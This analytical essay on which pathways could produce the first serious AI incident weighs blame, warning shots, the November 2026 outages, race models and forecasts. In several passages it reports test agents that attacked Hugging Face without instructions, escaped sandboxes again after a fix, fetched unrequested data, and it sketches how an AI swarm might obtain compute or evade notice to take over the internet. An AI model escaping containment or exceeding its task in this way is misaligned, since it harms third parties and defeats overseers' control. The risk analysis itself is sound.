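Describing AI as having a mind also affects who gets the blame. Joseph Steinberg, a cybersecurity consultant, told Fortune in October 2026 that an AI's owners should be criminally responsible if it hacks somebody, since they get the profits, and that it is "insane" to call the AI an autonomous being. He thinks companies could easily avoid many incidents involving AI models on the internet by testing the models on computers that aren't connected to it.

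He is right that "the AI escaped" can hide a series of human decisions. People at OpenAI saw the June alert and let the tests continue, and people at Anthropic left test models connected to the internet. An AI cannot pay a fine or go to prison. If a company persuades a court or the public that its agent was responsible, the victim may have nobody to claim against.

Criminal charges might be difficult even if everyone stopped talking about AI systems as autonomous beings. Hacking laws generally require that a person broke in knowingly or intentionally, and no one at OpenAI intended the attack on Hugging Face. Prosecutors would probably need a law that punishes recklessness with dangerous AI. A civil negligence claim looks easier, since the victim would only have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care.

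Companies also take a risk by stressing how independent their agents are. A company that blamed its agent for a disaster would help prove that the disaster met the conditions on conduct in California's law.

Companies and journalists can also make an agent sound more independent than it was. According to Lake, Anthropic first told Axios that a Claude model had bypassed a paywall to reach voting data in Georgia. The state later said Anthropic had confirmed that the model had not bypassed anything and had used a public website. The model had still gone looking for data no one had asked it to fetch, a more ordinary failure that is easier to fix.

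## Whether a first incident would be recognised as one

The first serious AI incident may not be the first that people acknowledge. Some incidents become public late, as when the near-boarding of the Chinese ship in the spring of 2026 was not reported until September. Others may never become public, because the victim cannot see which model was involved and the company that can see it has little reason to tell anyone. People can also blame AI for something it did not do, as some did during a run of computer failures in November 2026.

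Differences in recognition can change which pathway seems to produce the first incident. Suppose one kind of serious incident has a hazard rate (the expected number of events per year) of 0.3, but people recognise AI's part in only 20% of cases. Another kind has a hazard rate of 0.1 and is recognised in 90% of cases. The first incident to happen has a 75% chance of being the more common kind, 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), but the first to be recognised has only a 40% chance, 0.06/(0.06 + 0.09). These figures are invented, but any pathway where AI's role is hard to recognise will look safer than it is.

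### What a warning shot would need

People who want to halt frontier AI development have a particular interest in this problem, because many of those they try to persuade would rather wait for a warning shot. In 2026 some supporters of a halt set out what such an event would need in order to produce effective action on superintelligence:

- It is likely enough to happen at all.
- It comes early enough for people to prevent something worse.
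- It is visceral, so that people notice it and feel its effects.
- It is sudden. If things get worse slowly, people get used to them.
- It surprises people who had thought such a thing implausible.
- People attribute it to AI, whether or not AI was really responsible.
- It leads to a backlash against AI development, rather than to more investment.
- Somebody has a workable policy ready.

They judged several kinds of event against the first seven conditions and left out the eighth, which depends little on the kind of event. Their verdicts on a pandemic and a cyberattack are nearly opposite for some conditions.

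| Condition | Pandemic started with AI help | AI-driven attack on critical infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Plausible, because safeguards are imperfect | Plausible, because AI agents already carry out intrusions |
| Early enough | Doubtful, because governments might be overwhelmed while AI development continued | Plausible |
| Visceral | Yes | Yes |
| Sudden | Yes | Doubtful, because attacks may get worse gradually |
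| Surprising | Yes | Doubtful, because people have expected such attacks for years |
| Attributed to AI | Doubtful | Probably |
| Backlash | Unlikely, because AI would help fight the disease | Unlikely, because people would want AI for defence |

A pandemic would be hard to attribute to AI. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and even finding a pathogen's origin would not show whether a chatbot had helped to make it. The best evidence would be the attacker's conversations with the model, but the company might not have kept them. A careful attacker would also spread the work over several accounts or use a model that no company monitors.

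A cyberattack is easier to trace but may not shock anyone. Two attacks that did not involve AI drew different reactions. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, which was technically impressive but made little lasting impression outside the security world. In 2021 criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company stopped pumping, and people noticed the disruption to their own lives as drivers queued for petrol and bought it in panic.

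The verdict on attribution for cyberattacks looks somewhat optimistic. Attackers now use AI so routinely that investigators will probably find some trace of it in the next big attack, but a trace would not prove that the attack would have failed without AI. When a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, AI's role was unconfirmed, at least at first.

The condition about backlash also reflects what its proponents want. If a hospital attack led every country to secure its hospitals' computers, the proponents would count that as a failed warning shot because AI development would continue, while someone mainly worried about further attacks on hospitals would call it a success.

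Because only the public's belief matters for the sixth condition, a false alarm could in principle meet all eight.

### The November outages

On 12 November 2026 Microsoft's email and office services failed for about a day. The next afternoon the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, stopped departures across the country. On Monday the 16th JPMorgan Chase's online banking went down. Protos' *A bad week for critical infrastructure* (2026) adds that United Airlines grounded or delayed departures for more than 90 minutes that day after pilots reported losing aircraft data. Apple's services and a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) had trouble on the 17th.

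The ground stop did the most damage. It affected more than 1.5 million passengers and contributed to over 18,000 cancellations in three days, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026). Protos reports that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy put the economic cost in the billions. If he is right, the losses exceeded the Californian level, so an event's size doesn't help distinguish an AI incident from an ordinary fault.

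On the Monday evening Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, told Fox News that "one guy that's very smart with tech" had suggested that a program that writes code and repairs itself had set off further changes elsewhere and overwhelmed systems too old to keep up. IBTimes UK's *Markwayne Mullin Cites 'Guy That's Very Smart With Tech' on AI Theory* (2026) notes that Mullin did not identify any such program or show that one had caused an outage. He was "98 percent" certain only that there had been no cyberattack. He also said that CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, had told him the incidents were unrelated.

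Mullin called the technology "SI", for super intelligence, and some reports took this to mean a superhuman machine. He was probably following a presidential order. On 29 September President Trump told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The text of the order in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* gives the new term the old one's legal definition. An American official who blames a billing error on super intelligence may therefore mean a fairly ordinary chatbot, and this ambiguity will make a real loss of control harder to recognise.

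The suspicion had some basis. The New Republic's *Markwayne Mullin’s Strategy for FAA Mess Is to Push Wild Theories* reports that the FAA launched SMART, an $875 million AI system for managing air traffic, nationwide on 10 November, three days before the ground stop. Duffy said SMART had played no role. In the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026), Herbert Lin, a cyber policy researcher at Stanford, said he could not understand six failures in a week, though he thought a common cause very unlikely. T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company, called pure coincidence "statistically improbable".

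The chance of a week with six or more large outages depends on how often such outages happen. If they occur independently at an average rate of one a week, the chance is about 0.06% in a given week, or 3% at some point in a year. At two a week, the chance over a year rises to about 58%. Journalists also report smaller failures once outages are already in the news. The National Weather Service's website had trouble for about an hour that Tuesday, and hardly anyone would have reported it in a quieter week.

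### The causes investigators gave

The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, explained the ground stop to Congress on 1 December. A technician from the contractor L3Harris had tried to install a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October and given up. He tried again on 13 November, not knowing that the fibre-optic line he was connecting had a fault. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* quotes Bedford as saying that the technician "forced it through". The second attempt set off a flood of signals through a backup copper line. Older equipment was soon receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, and radio and radar became unreliable at 17 of the 22 regional control centres.

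L3Harris instead blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. The Irish Times' *Contractor errors and network glitches led to US air travel outage* (2026) notes that the company's statement did not mention any mistake by the contractor. Both accounts may be partly true, and Bedford's came from a preliminary analysis. On 2 December Duffy asked for an independent investigation. The two sides still dispute how much blame L3Harris deserves, but neither has suggested that AI was involved.

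Microsoft denied an AI link almost at once. Its statement of 13 November, which *What caused massive Microsoft outage?* (2026) reproduces, called the failure "not related to cyber or AI / agents". Marcus Rogers, who directs a cyber forensics laboratory at Purdue, objected to statements like this. He asked how companies that did not yet know the cause could know what it wasn't. That was a fair complaint at the time, but Microsoft later gave a detailed and rather dull explanation:

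- An update that began rolling out in July contained a hidden defect, which appeared only under heavy load on newer servers.
- About 15 hours before the outage, traffic from Teams, the company's meeting software, moved to the servers that also handled email.
- Nearly 14% of the servers' capacity was already out of service for an unrelated reason.

When servers stopped responding during a major global Microsoft outage, the system sent their traffic to others, which then failed too. Microsoft's post-incident report also ruled out AI tools as a cause, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). Microsoft sells AI, so it has an incentive not to blame it, but its own engineers could easily expose a false account this specific.

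JPMorgan said only that a software bug had affected hardware on its own premises. The cause of United's trouble is less clear.

### Hurried patching

A more careful theory is that AI contributed indirectly. AI tools find so many software flaws that organisations have to install fixes in a hurry, and a hurried fix can break something. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, both made versions of this claim. The Straits Times' *Patching in the AI age* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025. Yuval Itzchakov, a founder of a security company, says in the article that emergency patches can go into core systems within hours, often without full testing.

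The mechanism is plausible, but the biggest outages did not come from rushed security fixes. L3Harris was replacing an ageing copper line due to be discontinued, and its technician had first attempted the work more than three weeks earlier. Microsoft introduced its defect gradually over several weeks, and ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that the defect was then present worldwide for more than three months without causing trouble.

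The NSA's outage fits much better. The agency called it a "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance", but Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the agency had been patching a flaw that people had found with a lot of help from AI. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) calls this the only one of the outages that anyone had explicitly and publicly tied to AI.

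If a patch for a flaw found by AI shut down a hospital, the failure would be hard to classify in any count of AI incidents. It could qualify under the OECD's definition, which includes harm that the use of AI leads to indirectly, even though the AI had done exactly what its users wanted. But the hospital would probably record it as a maintenance problem. The public could therefore overlook an outage that AI contributed to, while blaming AI for a router problem in Arkansas that it didn't cause.

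Leaving flaws unfixed is unsafe, but most fixes can probably wait for proper testing. Attackers were known to have exploited 1,363 of the roughly 100,000 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, or about 1.4%, though it is hard to know in advance which ones they will choose.

### Early failures that look harmless

The pseudonymous writer Gwern doubts that people would recognise even a genuine warning. In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, he argues that the term is circular, because people who ask for a warning shot want an event that will convince them but will not say what that event is. He uses the term for events in which nothing bad happened. People who already worry about AI will see such an event as a narrow escape, while others will see it as a small bug that the company can fix.

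Gwern's example is Sydney, the personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Sydney threatened users, but people knew it could not carry out the threats, so they laughed and made memes of them. An early attempt at deception or manipulation will usually be clumsy too. Gwern compares it to a small child's threat to kill you. Adults laugh because they know that nearly all children grow out of it, but nobody has the same assurance about AI.

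He also describes how industrial accidents happen. Small faults occur, nothing bad follows, and people with work to finish conclude that the faults do not matter. After an accident, investigators find warnings everywhere. OpenAI's staff did much the same when they let the hacking test continue after the June alert. The agents' takeover of a quiet German wiki is close to the comical, harmless sort of failure he has in mind.

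The circularity is a problem for anyone who plans to wait for a first incident. It is less of a problem for a definition like Kokotajlo's, which sorts events afterwards by how people reacted. A sceptic can also avoid it by writing down beforehand which events would change their mind. If someone had said in 2025 that they would worry once agents broke into another company without instructions, the events of July would have met that condition. People rarely make such commitments, and no one can force them to keep one.

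Serious harm would not necessarily solve the problem either, since most regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX only after its second fatal crash.

### Whether a shock slows a race

Even if everyone agreed that AI had caused a disaster, companies might not slow down. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) models two competitors racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, where the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe would hurt both equally. He concludes that smaller disasters beforehand will not deter them from racing.

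A simplified version shows why. Let V be the winner's prize, p the chance that the first deployment causes a catastrophe, and D the cost of that catastrophe to each competitor. The loser gets nothing. If a company is sure that its rival will otherwise deploy, its expected payoffs are

deploy first: (1 − p)V − pD

wait: −pD

The difference is (1 − p)V, which does not depend on D. With V at 100 and p at 10%, deploying first is better by 90, whether D is 1,000 or a million. A shock that persuaded the company to raise p to 50% would reduce this advantage to 50, and the company would still deploy.

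The result depends heavily on what the company believes its rival will do. If the rival would hold back for as long as the company did, waiting would bring no prize and no catastrophe, for a payoff of zero. Deploying would be worth 90 − 0.1D, which is negative once D exceeds 900. Tan cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable for about this reason, and replies that their model describes the situation before a race begins, while his describes a race already under way.

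The cancellation also requires both competitors to be equally likely to cause the catastrophe. If a company thinks its own system is more dangerous, D counts against deploying. If it thinks its own is safer, which is probably the more common view among AI companies, a larger D gives it even more reason to race.

The main reply is that a conspicuous failure makes it possible to discuss regulation. Rules that apply to both competitors can give each a reason to expect restraint from the other. The model leaves this out by assuming that the rival will go ahead. Tan's own remedies also need governments to act. One is private liability, a penalty L that falls only on the company whose system causes the harm. Because the company avoids this penalty by waiting, it does not cancel out when the company compares waiting with going ahead. In the example above, waiting becomes better once L exceeds 900.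 Legislators would find such a law hard to pass in a year without a disaster, so a disaster could slow the race through politics even if it did not directly change the companies' calculations.

### What happened after July 2026

The Hugging Face breach did affect how AI companies talked. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a more cautious pace of development, citing the breach as a warning. He wrote that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm of agents might take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports that cybersecurity experts questioned how realistic this was, because the internet is fragmented and a botnet of AI agents would need a lot of resources.

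The race continued, with OpenAI beginning to release GPT-6 Astra in September and Anthropic releasing stronger models in September and November. Tan's model would predict roughly this, but the releases are weak support for the model because companies also release models to keep customers, and the breach did far less harm than the disasters he has in mind.

Federal officials were willing to discuss AI safety, but they still described AI as a race. On 29 September technology executives and officials presented a voluntary White House accord on developing AI safely, and Trump signed the order that renamed the technology. Hindustan Times reports that the renaming was meant to improve the public's opinion of AI. It cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails. The Tribune's *Inaugurating the era of Super Intelligence* reports that Amodei said "we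 can win safely", while Clayton described American leadership in AI as the most important thing for national security.

California was less friendly, and by mid-November it had accused OpenAI of having "misled and endangered the public" by testing models without safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. Such an accusation comes closer to private liability than anything in the White House accord, because one company bears the consequences. Governor Gavin Newsom was still complaining that there was no federal regulation.

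It is hard to say how much of this the breach caused. California passed its main AI law in 2025, and the backlash that Hindustan Times describes came mostly from worries about electricity prices and jobs. The reply about regulation therefore holds for discussion, but there is much less evidence that the breach produced binding rules.

The response to the ground stop is a clearer example of a crisis helping an existing policy. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* quotes Duffy asking for $50 billion on 13 October, a month before the failure, although WHDH's *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* reports that he nearly doubled his funding request to that amount afterwards. The outage strengthened his argument, but several important lawmakers still doubted that Congress would approve the full amount.

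CISA, the agency that would have to distinguish an AI attack from a faulty router, has not had the same support. In the spring the administration proposed cutting its programmes by $700 million, and it has lost more than 1,000 employees since Trump returned to office, according to Mother Jones. Asked at a House hearing in November whether the cuts had been a mistake, Mullin did not answer directly.

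## Comparing the pathways by likelihood and severity

Which of the five pathways is most likely to produce the first serious incident depends on how much harm an incident must cause to count as serious. A pathway that produces many minor incidents has a good chance of causing the first disruption at a single company or hospital. Its chance of causing the first catastrophe depends more on how often its incidents escalate.

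### The race formula

For pathway i and level of harm s, the hazard rate is

rate of i at s = attempts per year × chance of success × chance that a success reaches s

An attempt can be a hacking campaign, the release of a worm, or a decision based on an AI's answer. If attackers run 400 campaigns a year, 10% succeed, and one success in ten badly disrupts the victim, they cause 4 such disruptions a year. If one success in 400 becomes a catastrophe, they cause one catastrophe every ten years on average.

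Suppose the rates are constant and the pathways independent. At any moment, each pathway's chance of causing an incident is proportional to its rate, so

chance that i comes first = rate of i / R

where R is the sum of all five rates. The chance of at least one incident within T years is 1 − e^(−RT).

The rates in this table are invented, though they are loosely in line with the evidence under the five pathway headings. Nobody has measured any of them. A catastrophe here means harm at the Californian level.

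| Pathway | Disruptions of one organisation per year | Chance of causing the first disruption | Catastrophes per year | Chance of causing the first catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion run by people | 4 | 57% | 0.10 | 43% |
| Agent outside its task | 2 | 29% | 0.03 | 13% |
| AI worm | 0.2 | 3% | 0.06 | 26% |
| Mistaken decision | 0.8 | 11% | 0.03 | 13% |
| Biological misuse | 0.01 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 4% |

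At these rates a disruption happens about every seven weeks, and the chance of a catastrophe within a year is 21%.

Intrusions are the most likely pathway to both disruptive and catastrophic incidents, while worms rise from fourth place for disruptive incidents to second for catastrophic ones. Catastrophic intrusions are 40 times rarer than disruptive ones, because most break-ins stop at one victim. Catastrophic worms are only about three times rarer than disruptive ones, because a worm that works at all tends to keep spreading. Biological misuse has the same rate at both levels because every successful attack is assumed to be a catastrophe, which is an oversimplification because a toxin can kill just one person.

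Intrusions rank above worms, but doubling the rate of worm catastrophes from 0.06 to 0.12 would reverse that order, giving worms a 41% chance of causing the first catastrophe and intrusions 34%. Nobody can currently estimate these rates to within a factor of two, so nobody can be confident about which would come first. By the European threshold, the first serious incident has already happened, because a self-driving car killed someone in 2018.

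### How rarity grows with size

The chance that a success reaches a given size is the hardest of the three factors to estimate. In *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*, a pseudonymous forecaster points out that the sizes of plagues, financial disasters and wars tend to follow a power law. The rate of events larger than s is then proportional to s^(−a), so very large events are rare, but much less rare than a bell curve would suggest.

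Cyberattacks may follow the same pattern. In April 2026, forecasters at Sentinel, a group that watches for global catastrophes, gave a 14% chance that a cyberattack or campaign would do more than $15 billion of damage within a year, and a 5% chance of more than about $78 billion (Sempere, 2026, *US seizes Iranian cargo ship, Iran-US peace talks uncertain, cyberattack estimates*). A power law through those two points has an exponent *a* of about 0.65, which makes an attack about 4.5 times rarer for every tenfold increase in damage. Both the estimates and the fit are rough. The forecasters' individual answers to the first question ranged from 5% to 25%, and the forecasts covered all cyberattacks, whether or not AI was involved.

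Their historical examples of attacks that caused over $15 billion in damage were MyDoom, Klez and Sobig, all email worms from the early 2000s. This supports the table's assumption that worms matter more as the damage grows. AI can already help people build worms that might spread widely. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) describes one that researchers at the security firm Calif built with help from AI models. It could hijack people's accounts on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, and spread to their contacts without anyone clicking on anything.

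### Rising rates and overlapping pathways

None of the real rates is likely to be constant. If all five grew in proportion, the first catastrophe would come sooner, but each pathway's chance of causing it would stay the same. The pathways' order changes only if some rates grow faster than others. A pathway's chance of coming first is the integral over time of its rate multiplied by the chance that no catastrophe has happened yet. If the worm rate in the table doubled at the end of each year and the others stayed constant, worms' chance of causing the first catastrophe would rise from 26% to about 57%, and the average wait for that catastrophe would fall from 4.3 years to 2.5.

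Faster AI progress may also raise the rate of extreme events much more than that of ordinary ones. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives experts' median forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress to 2030. The experts put the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population by 2030 at 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress, about 12 times as high. They forecast cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 of $46 billion with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress, only about 1.5 times as much. These losses are far above a billion dollars but come from a huge number of separate crimes, so they would not count as one incident at the Californian level.

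The pathways also overlap. For example, a criminal who uses AI agents to break into a software company and plant a worm there is on two pathways. If half of the worm catastrophes in the table were also intrusions, the total rate would be 0.20 instead of 0.23, and the chance of a catastrophe within a year would be 18%. The five pathways' chances of causing the first catastrophe would then add up to 115%, because some events would be counted twice. An analyst can avoid double counting by sorting events by intent, one of seven dimensions that *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses to describe AI risks. But this requires knowing the attacker's intent, and in July Hugging Face could not tell who had attacked it or why.

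The pathways are also not independent if a common cause affects several of their rates. A flaw like PHP2Shell or a much better open-weight model would help both worms and intruders. Suppose nobody knows how dangerous the current generation of AI is, and the total rate of catastrophes is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.44 a year. The average is still 0.23, but the chance of a catastrophe within five years is 49%, compared with 68% if the rate were known to be 0.23.

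One harm can also make another worse. A cyberattack on hospitals, for example, would kill more people during an epidemic. Bales (2025) argues in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* that harms such as disinformation and concentrated power could interact and together amount to a catastrophe, even if none would be catastrophic alone. Adding up the five rates misses these interactions because it treats each incident as if it happened on its own.

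### Which causes forecasters expect

The institute's survey also provides the most useful comparison of causes. In May and June 2026, the institute asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert put it at 62% and the median superforecaster at 70%, but the public at only 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. Transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon ranked lower.

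The forecasters thus rated mistakes and cyberattacks about equally, but in the invented table catastrophic intrusions are more than three times as common as catastrophic mistakes. If mistakes also had a rate of 0.10, intrusions and mistakes would each have a 33% chance of causing the first catastrophe, and worms would have a 20% chance.

There are decent reasons not to make that change. The question covers the period to 2050, by which time AI may control much of the electricity grid, and the most common cause over those 24 years may not be the first. The forecasters also answered before the July breach and the autumn's wave of AI-run intrusions. Still, their ranking is evidence against the idea that hacking is the only serious candidate for the first catastrophe.

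MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* is a larger study with more detailed numbers, but it is less useful for this purpose. In it, 272 experts judged 24 AI risks and gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years if organisations carried on as usual. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or the collapse of democratic norms. The experts put the chance at 21.5% for the risk of AI having dangerous capabilities, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). MIT Sloan reports that with practical, affordable precautions the figure was 12%, the same as for weapons and cyberattacks.

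If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of becoming a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. Hardly anybody thinks a catastrophe is that likely in the next five years, so either the risks overlap heavily or the experts' estimates are too high. Some overlap is obvious, since the category for dangerous capabilities covers weapons development and hacking, which also have their own category. That category combines cyberattacks with biological weapons, so the study's estimates don't show which of the two is more likely to come first.

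In the summer of 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that AI already posed very real risks to cybersecurity, that biological risks "may soon follow", and that serious risks from autonomous AI might not be far behind. If he was predicting the order in which these risks would cause incidents, the July breach contradicted him within weeks, because AI agents attacked another company on their own before anyone had confirmed an AI-assisted biological attack. But the breach did little harm, so the order he gave could still prove right for catastrophes.

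### How soon forecasters expect a catastrophe

In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that a major AI-driven event, if one happens, would come by 2031, and a 50% chance that it would come by 2035. The experts thought such an event 62% likely to happen at all, so their overall probabilities are about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. (The institute may have meant the 25% to apply whether or not the event ever happens, in which case the 2031 figure is 25%.) These figures imply a hazard rate of roughly 3–5% a year, far below the invented total of 23%. The rates differ partly because the survey's financial threshold is a hundred times California's.

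Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, are much more worried. Their forecast for *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, which covers events causing at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, rose from 75% to 80% by the autumn of 2025. That implies a chance of about 26% a year. For a version with a higher threshold, at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage, the forecast was 25% in December 2024, with 36 forecasters, and 40% by the autumn of 2025, with 41.

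Metaculus's 40% is hard to reconcile with the institute's survey. Any malfunction that killed 1,000 people or did $200 billion of damage would also meet the survey's lower thresholds, so it cannot be more likely than the event in the survey. Yet 40% is about two and a half times the experts' 16%, and well above even the 25%. The survey is probably the better guide because it is more recent and drew on recruited experts rather than 41 volunteers. But forecasters in an earlier institute survey badly underestimated how soon AI would match virologists on a troubleshooting test.

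Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* is closer to Metaculus. In late October 2025, users betting play money put the chance of a billion-dollar loss or 100 deaths at 25% by the end of 2026, 54% by the end of 2028 and 71% by the end of 2030, or about 24% a year. The figure for 2026 had been 34% in July 2025. No publicly known event had met the market's conditions by early December 2026, which was the more likely outcome under a 25% forecast.

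Some of the disagreement comes from the rules on what counts. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* notes that the Metaculus questions exclude disasters that people order an AI to cause or that result from human negligence, such as a failure to monitor the AI. A much worse version of the July breach might therefore not count, because OpenAI had not been watching its agents closely enough. Manifold excludes ordinary software bugs, simple single-purpose models, and disasters that a person plans using AI only as a research assistant. A hacker could use AI to write an elite exploit, release an ordinary worm and do $10 billion of damage without clearly qualifying under either set of rules, even though this is among the more plausible ways to do that much damage.

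A looser definition causes the opposite problem. When Manifold users bet on "the first real AI safety incident", one objected that a Tesla driving itself into a truck would qualify, and that this had already happened.

Very few people have bet on the markets about agents that act outside their task. In May 2026, Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident*, with 26 traders, gave a 25% chance that one would cause more than $100 million in damage that year. The July breach probably fell well short of that, since Amodei called its economic damage minimal. Another Manifold market, with seven traders, gave a 21% chance in April that an AI agent would seriously damage the large company using it. Prices like these can be inconsistent. At one point Manifold had a 56% chance of an AI disaster killing at least 10,000 people before 2029, but only a 55% chance of one killing at least 1,000.

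The few forecasts that have come due are little help. *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) asked Metaculus users whether, by the end of 2024, people would widely blame an AI cyberattack for a disaster of that size in a G20 country. Forecasters gave it about a 1% chance, and it did not happen. *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (Metaculus, 2023) had the same deadline and a forecast of 0.4%, and that event did not happen either. Forecasts of 5% on both questions would have looked almost as accurate.

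### McCluskey's forecasts of alarm

In 2021 the investor and blogger Peter McCluskey estimated how likely various events were to set off a "fire alarm" about AI. He defined this as something that would make 90% of AI researchers sound more worried than Brian Christian, who wrote a book on AI alignment, did at the time. He gave worms a 10% chance of setting off an alarm and a 60% chance of causing major damage that people would blame on something else, most likely the humans who made them. He gave misbehaving AI assistants a 30% chance of setting off an alarm and a 30% chance of causing several well-publicised failures without a clear alarm.

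On these numbers, worms are slightly more likely than assistants to cause serious trouble (70% compared with 60%). But serious trouble from assistants is 3.5 times as likely to cause an alarm (50% compared with 14%). The first serious incident and the first alarming one could therefore easily come from different pathways.

McCluskey admitted that he had made the numbers up and did not plan to defend them. He gave no deadline, so nobody can score them properly. So far his higher figure for alarm about assistants looks sensible, because OpenAI's agents worried the heads of rival companies, while nobody had confirmed an AI worm outside a laboratory. It is too early to judge his prediction that the spectacular failures would come too shortly before human-level AI to be much of a warning.

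### Amodei's botnet warning

Amodei's September 2026 warning of an internet-wide botnet was much more specific. The 6–12 months he gave run from mid-March to mid-September 2027, so the warning has not yet failed. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet* quotes him as writing only that a swarm "could be capable of" such a takeover, so the warning may be hard to judge even afterwards. Even if no botnet appears, a swarm with that ability might have existed inside a well-guarded laboratory.

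Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* quotes his reasoning at greater length. He starts from the July breach and thinks more capable agents with the same tendencies could have caused a catastrophe. He notes that similar but less severe incidents have happened at other companies, including Anthropic. In terms of the race formula, he is claiming that attempts will continue and that the chance of a success becoming enormous is rising fast.

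Some critics doubt that the attempts will continue. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, calls the security of OpenAI's sandboxes "extremely lax" and says the agents did what their training rewarded. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne who also advises OpenAI, blames negligence. If they are right, better containment should make such attacks much rarer. But that may not be easy to achieve, since OpenAI's agents got out again after the company closed the first exit.

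Others doubt that a swarm could grow so large. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify told Sabin that taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, points out that AI agents need models and computing power, whereas an ordinary botnet costs little to run. (He is not the Robert Lee who runs Dragos.) The supplier of a commercial model can cut the agents off. Agents using an open-weight model avoid that problem, but somebody has to pay for the computers they run on.

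The Toronto worm avoided that cost by running its model on captured GPUs. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, suggests in the same Hürriyet report that an AI could also run on an outside cloud service, either by paying with money it had obtained or by avoiding the owner's notice. Both methods might work for a while, but the shortage of computing power is still a strong reason to doubt that an AI could take over the whole internet. Two million hijacked TV boxes would match only about 40 data-centre chips, so an internet-wide swarm would need to capture or rent data-centre hardware, which companies watch much more closely.

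Amodei's scenario involves hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Another rough check on its probability is to extend the power law from Sentinel's forecasts, which gives about a 2% chance a year of a cyberattack that does $300 billion of damage. Sentinel made those forecasts before the July breach, so the figure might reasonably be two or three times higher now. But it covers every kind of cyberattack, not just a takeover of the internet by agents acting on their own. A probability of a few per cent for Amodei's scenario within his time limit therefore looks high, though even that would be alarming for damage on this scale.

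A swarm could do serious harm without taking over the internet. Rahul Madduluri, a founder of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that persistent swarms can already cause many billions of dollars in damage by compromising only a few widely used software suppliers. Something similar happened by accident in 2024, when a faulty software update from one security company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world.

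## Early warning signs and how reliable they are

Nobody can measure how often each pathway leads to a serious incident, so people look for signs that one is getting closer. They test what AI models can do and how they behave when nobody has asked for an attack, and they track real events such as near misses. All three have given some useful warning in 2026, but none can be used to predict when an incident will happen, and the public often learns of a sign after the danger has begun.

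### Tests of capability

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking ability by having them attack simulated company networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with no way in built on purpose, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first try and then in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The fastest run cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra also solved it in every run it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

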